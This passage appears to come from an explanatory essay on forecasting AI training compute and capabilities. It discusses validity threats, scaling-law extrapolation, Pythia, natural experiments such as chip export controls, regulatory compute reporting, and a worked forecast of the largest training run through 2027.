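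Laws and forecasts can also change the behaviour they describe. A legal threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP gives a developer some reason to keep a run just below it, so the count of models above the threshold may fall without any change in capability. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass certain loss levels until they can monitor their models better. If they agreed, the forecast of new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 would help stop the trend before it reached that range. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adjust to the new rules.

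Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining loss to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which raises capability without lowering the loss. A forecaster who had fitted capability to loss before the limit would underestimate the capability of every model trained under it.

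## What designed data could add

Nobody can afford the ideal experiment at the frontier, so researchers use cheaper substitutes. König and colleagues argue that each substitute relies on an extra assumption. They call these assumptions threats to validity and sort them into four types borrowed from the social sciences.

- Statistical validity is about whether a finite, noisy sample gives a reliable estimate. Only seven systems in Costa's audit have both a compute figure and a time horizon, so an eighth could move the fitted slope a lot.
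- Internal validity is about whether an association reflects a cause. If a developer's larger models also had cleaner training data, their higher scores don't show what size did on its own.
- External validity is about whether an effect found with one training recipe holds for another. The best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) usually falls as models grow, so the best setting for a small model may be wrong for a large one.
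- Construct validity is about whether a study measured what its question asks about. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on private documents several times over, to learn how much it would memorise in pretraining, when it sees most documents once. Repetition increases memorisation, so these studies tend to overstate the leak.

### What each saving costs

Researchers who train small models in place of a large one keep internal validity, because they control what varies, and can get statistical validity by training enough of them. They risk external validity, because the results may not hold for the large model. DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but several groups have found that scaling laws hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Abilities that appear only above a certain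 size also can't be observed in smaller models. Small runs alone can't show whether an extrapolation will hold, so someone eventually has to train a bigger model to check.

Other researchers test the full-size model but replace the treatment or the outcome with one that takes less compute, which threatens construct validity. For example, predicting a benchmark score from a small subset of the benchmark's questions works badly for the strongest models, which forecasters care about most.

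Observational comparisons require almost no new compute, since developers have already trained the models. Their main weakness is internal validity. Samples are also often small, and enlarging them by pooling model families averages effects that may differ between families. The pooled estimate can be precise and still be wrong for a given developer's next model.

In a single-run design, researchers treat parts of one training run as the subjects of an experiment. One study compared word pieces that narrowly made it into a tokeniser's vocabulary with others that narrowly missed it. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. However, all the pieces share one set of parameters, and training on one can change how the model handles another. König and colleagues call this interference and say that the literature has mostly ignored it. A single run also has only one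 compute budget, so forecasters can't use it to learn what a larger budget would have done.

### Model families that vary mainly in size

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes of language model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model saw about 300 billion tokens in the same order and with the same batch size. Differences between them therefore can't come from the date, the developer or the choice of text, as they can among other released models. The public data and code also allow direct interventions. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs with most pronouns made feminine, and the models' measured gender bias fell.

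Other things still vary besides size. The learning rate is about eight times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the model with 1 billion parameters has 16 layers while the one with 410 million has 24. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less data per parameter.

One set of eight models took 136,070 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. Biderman and colleagues trained a second set on text without near-duplicates, then retrained both sets with more uniform settings, for a total of 544,280 hours. The published hours and token counts allow a check that closed models rule out. The counting rule gives the largest model

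6 × (11.3 × 10⁹) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) = 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

At the A100's peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the training run's 72,300 chip-hours would have allowed 8.1 × 10²² FLOP. The run used about 25% of that. An analyst who assumed 40% utilisation, in the middle of Epoch AI's usual range, would have overestimated the compute by 60%.

Biderman and colleagues trained each size only once per dataset, because 25 repeats would have cost about $10 million. The lack of repeats matters more for some tests than others. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rises steadily with size from 18.5% to 70.5%. On a pronoun test called WSC, six of the eight sizes score between 36% and 39%, but the models with 410 million and 12 billion parameters score about 55%. With one run per size, nobody can tell whether those two higher scores come from size or luck. The largest model used only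 about a 25,000th of Grok 4's estimated compute.

### Small runs extrapolated upward

A scaling law fitted to small runs can be used to predict the result of a larger one. Many researchers distrust laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute the problems with such laws to poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

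Small models need careful tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore hurts small models most, and an analyst who doesn't tune them carefully will probably overestimate how much scale helps.

Tuning small models takes relatively little compute because compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and data grow together. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 with 34 million. Assigning settings at random also avoids a problem with observational data, which is that developers save their best recipes for their largest runs.

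The error grows with distance from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed well near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. The same problem affected their comparison of two transformer designs that place the normalisation layers differently. The newer design, pre-norm, did better at every size they compared. Curves fitted with a separate irreducible loss for each design predicted that the older one would win at larger sizes, but with a shared irreducible loss pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune, which the extrapolation didn't show.

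Other studies have extrapolated much further. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to particle-physics models that used up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. The law's predictions of their loss were off by at most 0.66%. The choice of formula can matter as much as how far it is extrapolated. On 112 high-compute language-model runs kept out of the fit, *Skaling* (2026) reports an average error of 0.6% for its own formula and nearly four times that for the Chinchilla law.

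These small percentage errors in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.2, of which 1.9 is irreducible, and the remaining 0.3 shrinks with compute as a power law with exponent 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues measured. A 0.6% error in the loss then corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute, and a 2.3% error to a factor of about 6. Forecasting the compute needed to reach a given loss therefore requires far more accuracy than forecasting the loss of a given run.

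Benchmark scores can be extrapolated over smaller increases in compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used for the fit, to within 3 percentage points on average. Lourie and colleagues warn that loss no longer reliably predicts benchmark scores when the training data change, and developers change their data with almost every release.

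### Outside shocks as instruments

Whitfill suggests another way to separate compute from the hidden quality of a developer's algorithms. An instrument is something outside the developer's control that changes how much compute it uses and affects its models in no other way. The estimate is a ratio:

effect of log compute = change in performance after the shock ÷ change in log compute after the shock

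The method measures both changes relative to developers that the shock did not affect. It requires good records but no training runs. An analyst can check whether the shock changed compute, but no data can confirm that it did not affect algorithms.

The US export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China, are an imperfect natural experiment for measuring how compute affects AI capabilities, because they may also have changed algorithmic research. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute after the controls, with relatively more work on compression, efficient inference and fine-tuning that needs less compute. The controls may not explain the whole shift, since ChatGPT was released and other things changed at about the same time.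 A shortage of chips could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

These two effects would bias the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose that performance depends on the logarithm of compute times algorithmic efficiency, and that the controls cut compute threefold. If scarcity made developers 1.5 times as efficient, the ratio would be

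ln(3 ÷ 1.5) ÷ ln 3 = 0.63

of the true effect, which is 37% too low. If the lost experiments left them 1.5 times less efficient, the estimate would be 37% too high. An analyst who doesn't know how efficiency changed can't even tell the direction of the error.

An older study, *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), treated the unexpected success of deep learning on graphics chips in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a natural experiment to study which organisations then took part in more AI research. This is a reasonable use of the event, but it would not work for estimating the effect of compute on capability, because the shock was itself a better algorithm.

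*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies an instrument directly to AI companies to test whether researchers can replace compute in AI research, which affects how much AI labour could help if chips ran short. It measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. A σ above 1 means that labour can largely replace compute, and a σ below 1 means that compute becomes a bottleneck.

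A company's own wages may rise because its researchers have become more productive, which would bias the estimate, so Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as the instrument. Their data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One version of their model gives a σ of 2.77, and the other, which assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models, gives 0.13. In the second version, the F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument affects relative wages, is 9.88, just below the customary minimum of 10.

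The input data are a bigger problem than the weak instrument. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. Their second model includes training compute as an explanatory variable, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation, which mostly explains the near-perfect fit. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong and plan randomised trials, which would provide better evidence.

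### Tests under fixed conditions

Capability forecasts also need tests that stay comparable over time. Costa recommends retesting a fixed panel of models whenever a benchmark changes. Because the models stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the test or how evaluators ran it. Forecasters would no longer have to assume that an hour on one version of METR's test equals an hour on the next. The panel would need roughly 30 models to detect a 10% distortion. With 31 models, 228 tasks and six attempts at each task, every revision would take about 42,000 attempts.

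The panel should consist mostly of open-weight models, because a developer can withdraw a closed one. Testing the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample would also raise the number of systems with both a compute figure and a time horizon from 7 to 42. However, the strongest models are mostly closed, so the panel would have the fewest members at the top of the scale, where new models score. The panel would also show only how two versions of a test relate to each other, and both could be poor measures of useful work.

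Matched inference budgets let each model use the same amount of computing to answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a score also depends on how a model divides its budget, and that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of turns. Evaluators should therefore test several budgets. Suppose one model solves 40% of tasks with a million tokens and 50% with ten million, while another solves 35% and 60%. The first model leads at the smaller budget but trails at the larger one.

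If each budget is ten times the one before, testing all of them costs only about 11% more than testing the largest alone. Deciding what to match across models is harder. A token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, so equal token limits do not mean equal compute or equal cost. A forecast of practical use also depends on how much customers will spend on each task, which the curve of performance against budget doesn't measure.

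Sampling tasks from real work by a fixed rule removes the evaluator's choice of what to test. An evaluator might take every fiftieth task that a company's engineers finish in a quarter, before anyone decides whether it suits AI. METR's developer trials randomised only the tasks people submitted, and OpenAI's internal success rates cover only work that researchers chose to delegate. The sample would also include vague or dull tasks, and tasks people think AI can't do.

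A random sample of 400 tasks would estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 5 percentage points. Timing people on those tasks, at four hours a task and $150 an hour, would cost $240,000, excluding grading. The sample would describe only one company in one quarter. The mix of work changes as people hand more of it to AI, so the evaluator would have to weight the results to a fixed mix of tasks to compare one year with the next. Many companies would refuse to share the work.

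### Mandatory and audited records

Laws could fill some gaps in the compute record without any experiment. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the compute and time used in training, and to share these records with the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they are classified as posing systemic risk. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act's count includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so it can exceed Epoch AI's figure for the same model.

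Regulators must protect the confidential details, and the Act does not require them to publish compute figures. It does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Even a list without figures would help, because forecasting how many models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP requires knowing only whether each model is above that threshold.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the developers they cover to produce safety documents and report incidents, but not to publish the compute used for each model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the GPU-hours of every job by purpose, such as research or serving customers, and publish audited totals. This would give forecasters a regular series for research compute, which they now estimate from investor documents for a handful of companies. Forecasters would still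 need utilisation rates to convert the hours into FLOP.

Complete records would remove missing-data bias, but not confounding. Suppose one developer has algorithms four times as efficient as a rival's, so it trains with a quarter of the compute, and the two models perform equally well. Even with complete records of both runs, the fourfold difference in compute would appear to have no effect on performance. Adding records from more pairs like this one would make the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

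Better records could reduce confounding if they included what a developer knew when it chose the size of a training run. König and colleagues note that analysts can adjust only for confounders they can observe. Results from the developer's small-scale experiments would be especially useful, because an analyst could compare developers whose early results were similar but who used different amounts of compute. No current law requires developers to report these results.

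### A forecast that states its data

Costa argues that a dated forecast should come with a description of the evidence behind it, including how the forecaster handled missing data and changes in measurement. A forecast of the largest training run at the end of 2027 could look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target | The most FLOP used to train any model released by 31 December 2027, counting pretraining and reinforcement learning but not teacher models |
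| Sample | The largest runs since GPT-4 in a saved copy of Epoch AI's database from 5 December 2026, plus GPT-6 Astra |
| Missing data | Three cases for GPT-6 Astra's undisclosed compute: below Grok 4's, 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Measurement version | Epoch AI's counting rules on the day of the copy, also applied to later models if the rules change |
| Sources | Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4; for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's remark about 100,000 GPUs and assumed run lengths and utilisation |
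| Backtest | The same procedure on archived data, with scoring dates fixed in advance |

The method extends the average growth since GPT-4 from September 2026 to the end of 2027, or about 1.3 years:

C(2027) = C₀ × g^1.3

C₀ is the largest run in September 2026, and g is the yearly growth that it implies.

| Case | C₀ | g | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra used less than Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5× | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
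| Middle estimate | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2.8× | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| High estimate | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.6× | 9.5 × 10²⁷ |

The highest forecast is about six times the lowest only because OpenAI has not disclosed one number. The range leaves out error in the GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures, larger runs that are not publicly known, and any change in the growth rate. To give a probability interval, a forecaster would have to include these and estimate how likely each case is. The specification also needs a rule for settling the forecast, such as accepting only estimates that Epoch AI grades "Likely" or better, because the winning model may not have a published compute figure either.

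The backtest must use the data available at the time of each forecast, since Epoch AI revises old estimates and adds models late. Costa recommends either checking how often the stated intervals contain the outcome or using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The backtest should also include periods after a change in measurement.

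The choice of scoring date can determine whether a forecast appears correct. Starting from GPT-4, the growth of 4× to 5× per year that Epoch AI expected in 2024 gives between 5 × 10²⁶ and 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4 came out that month at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, just inside the range. For July 2026 the same rates give at least 2 × 10²⁷, but Grok 4 was still the largest run on record. A forecaster who picked the scoring date after seeing these results could report either a success or a miss by a factor of four.
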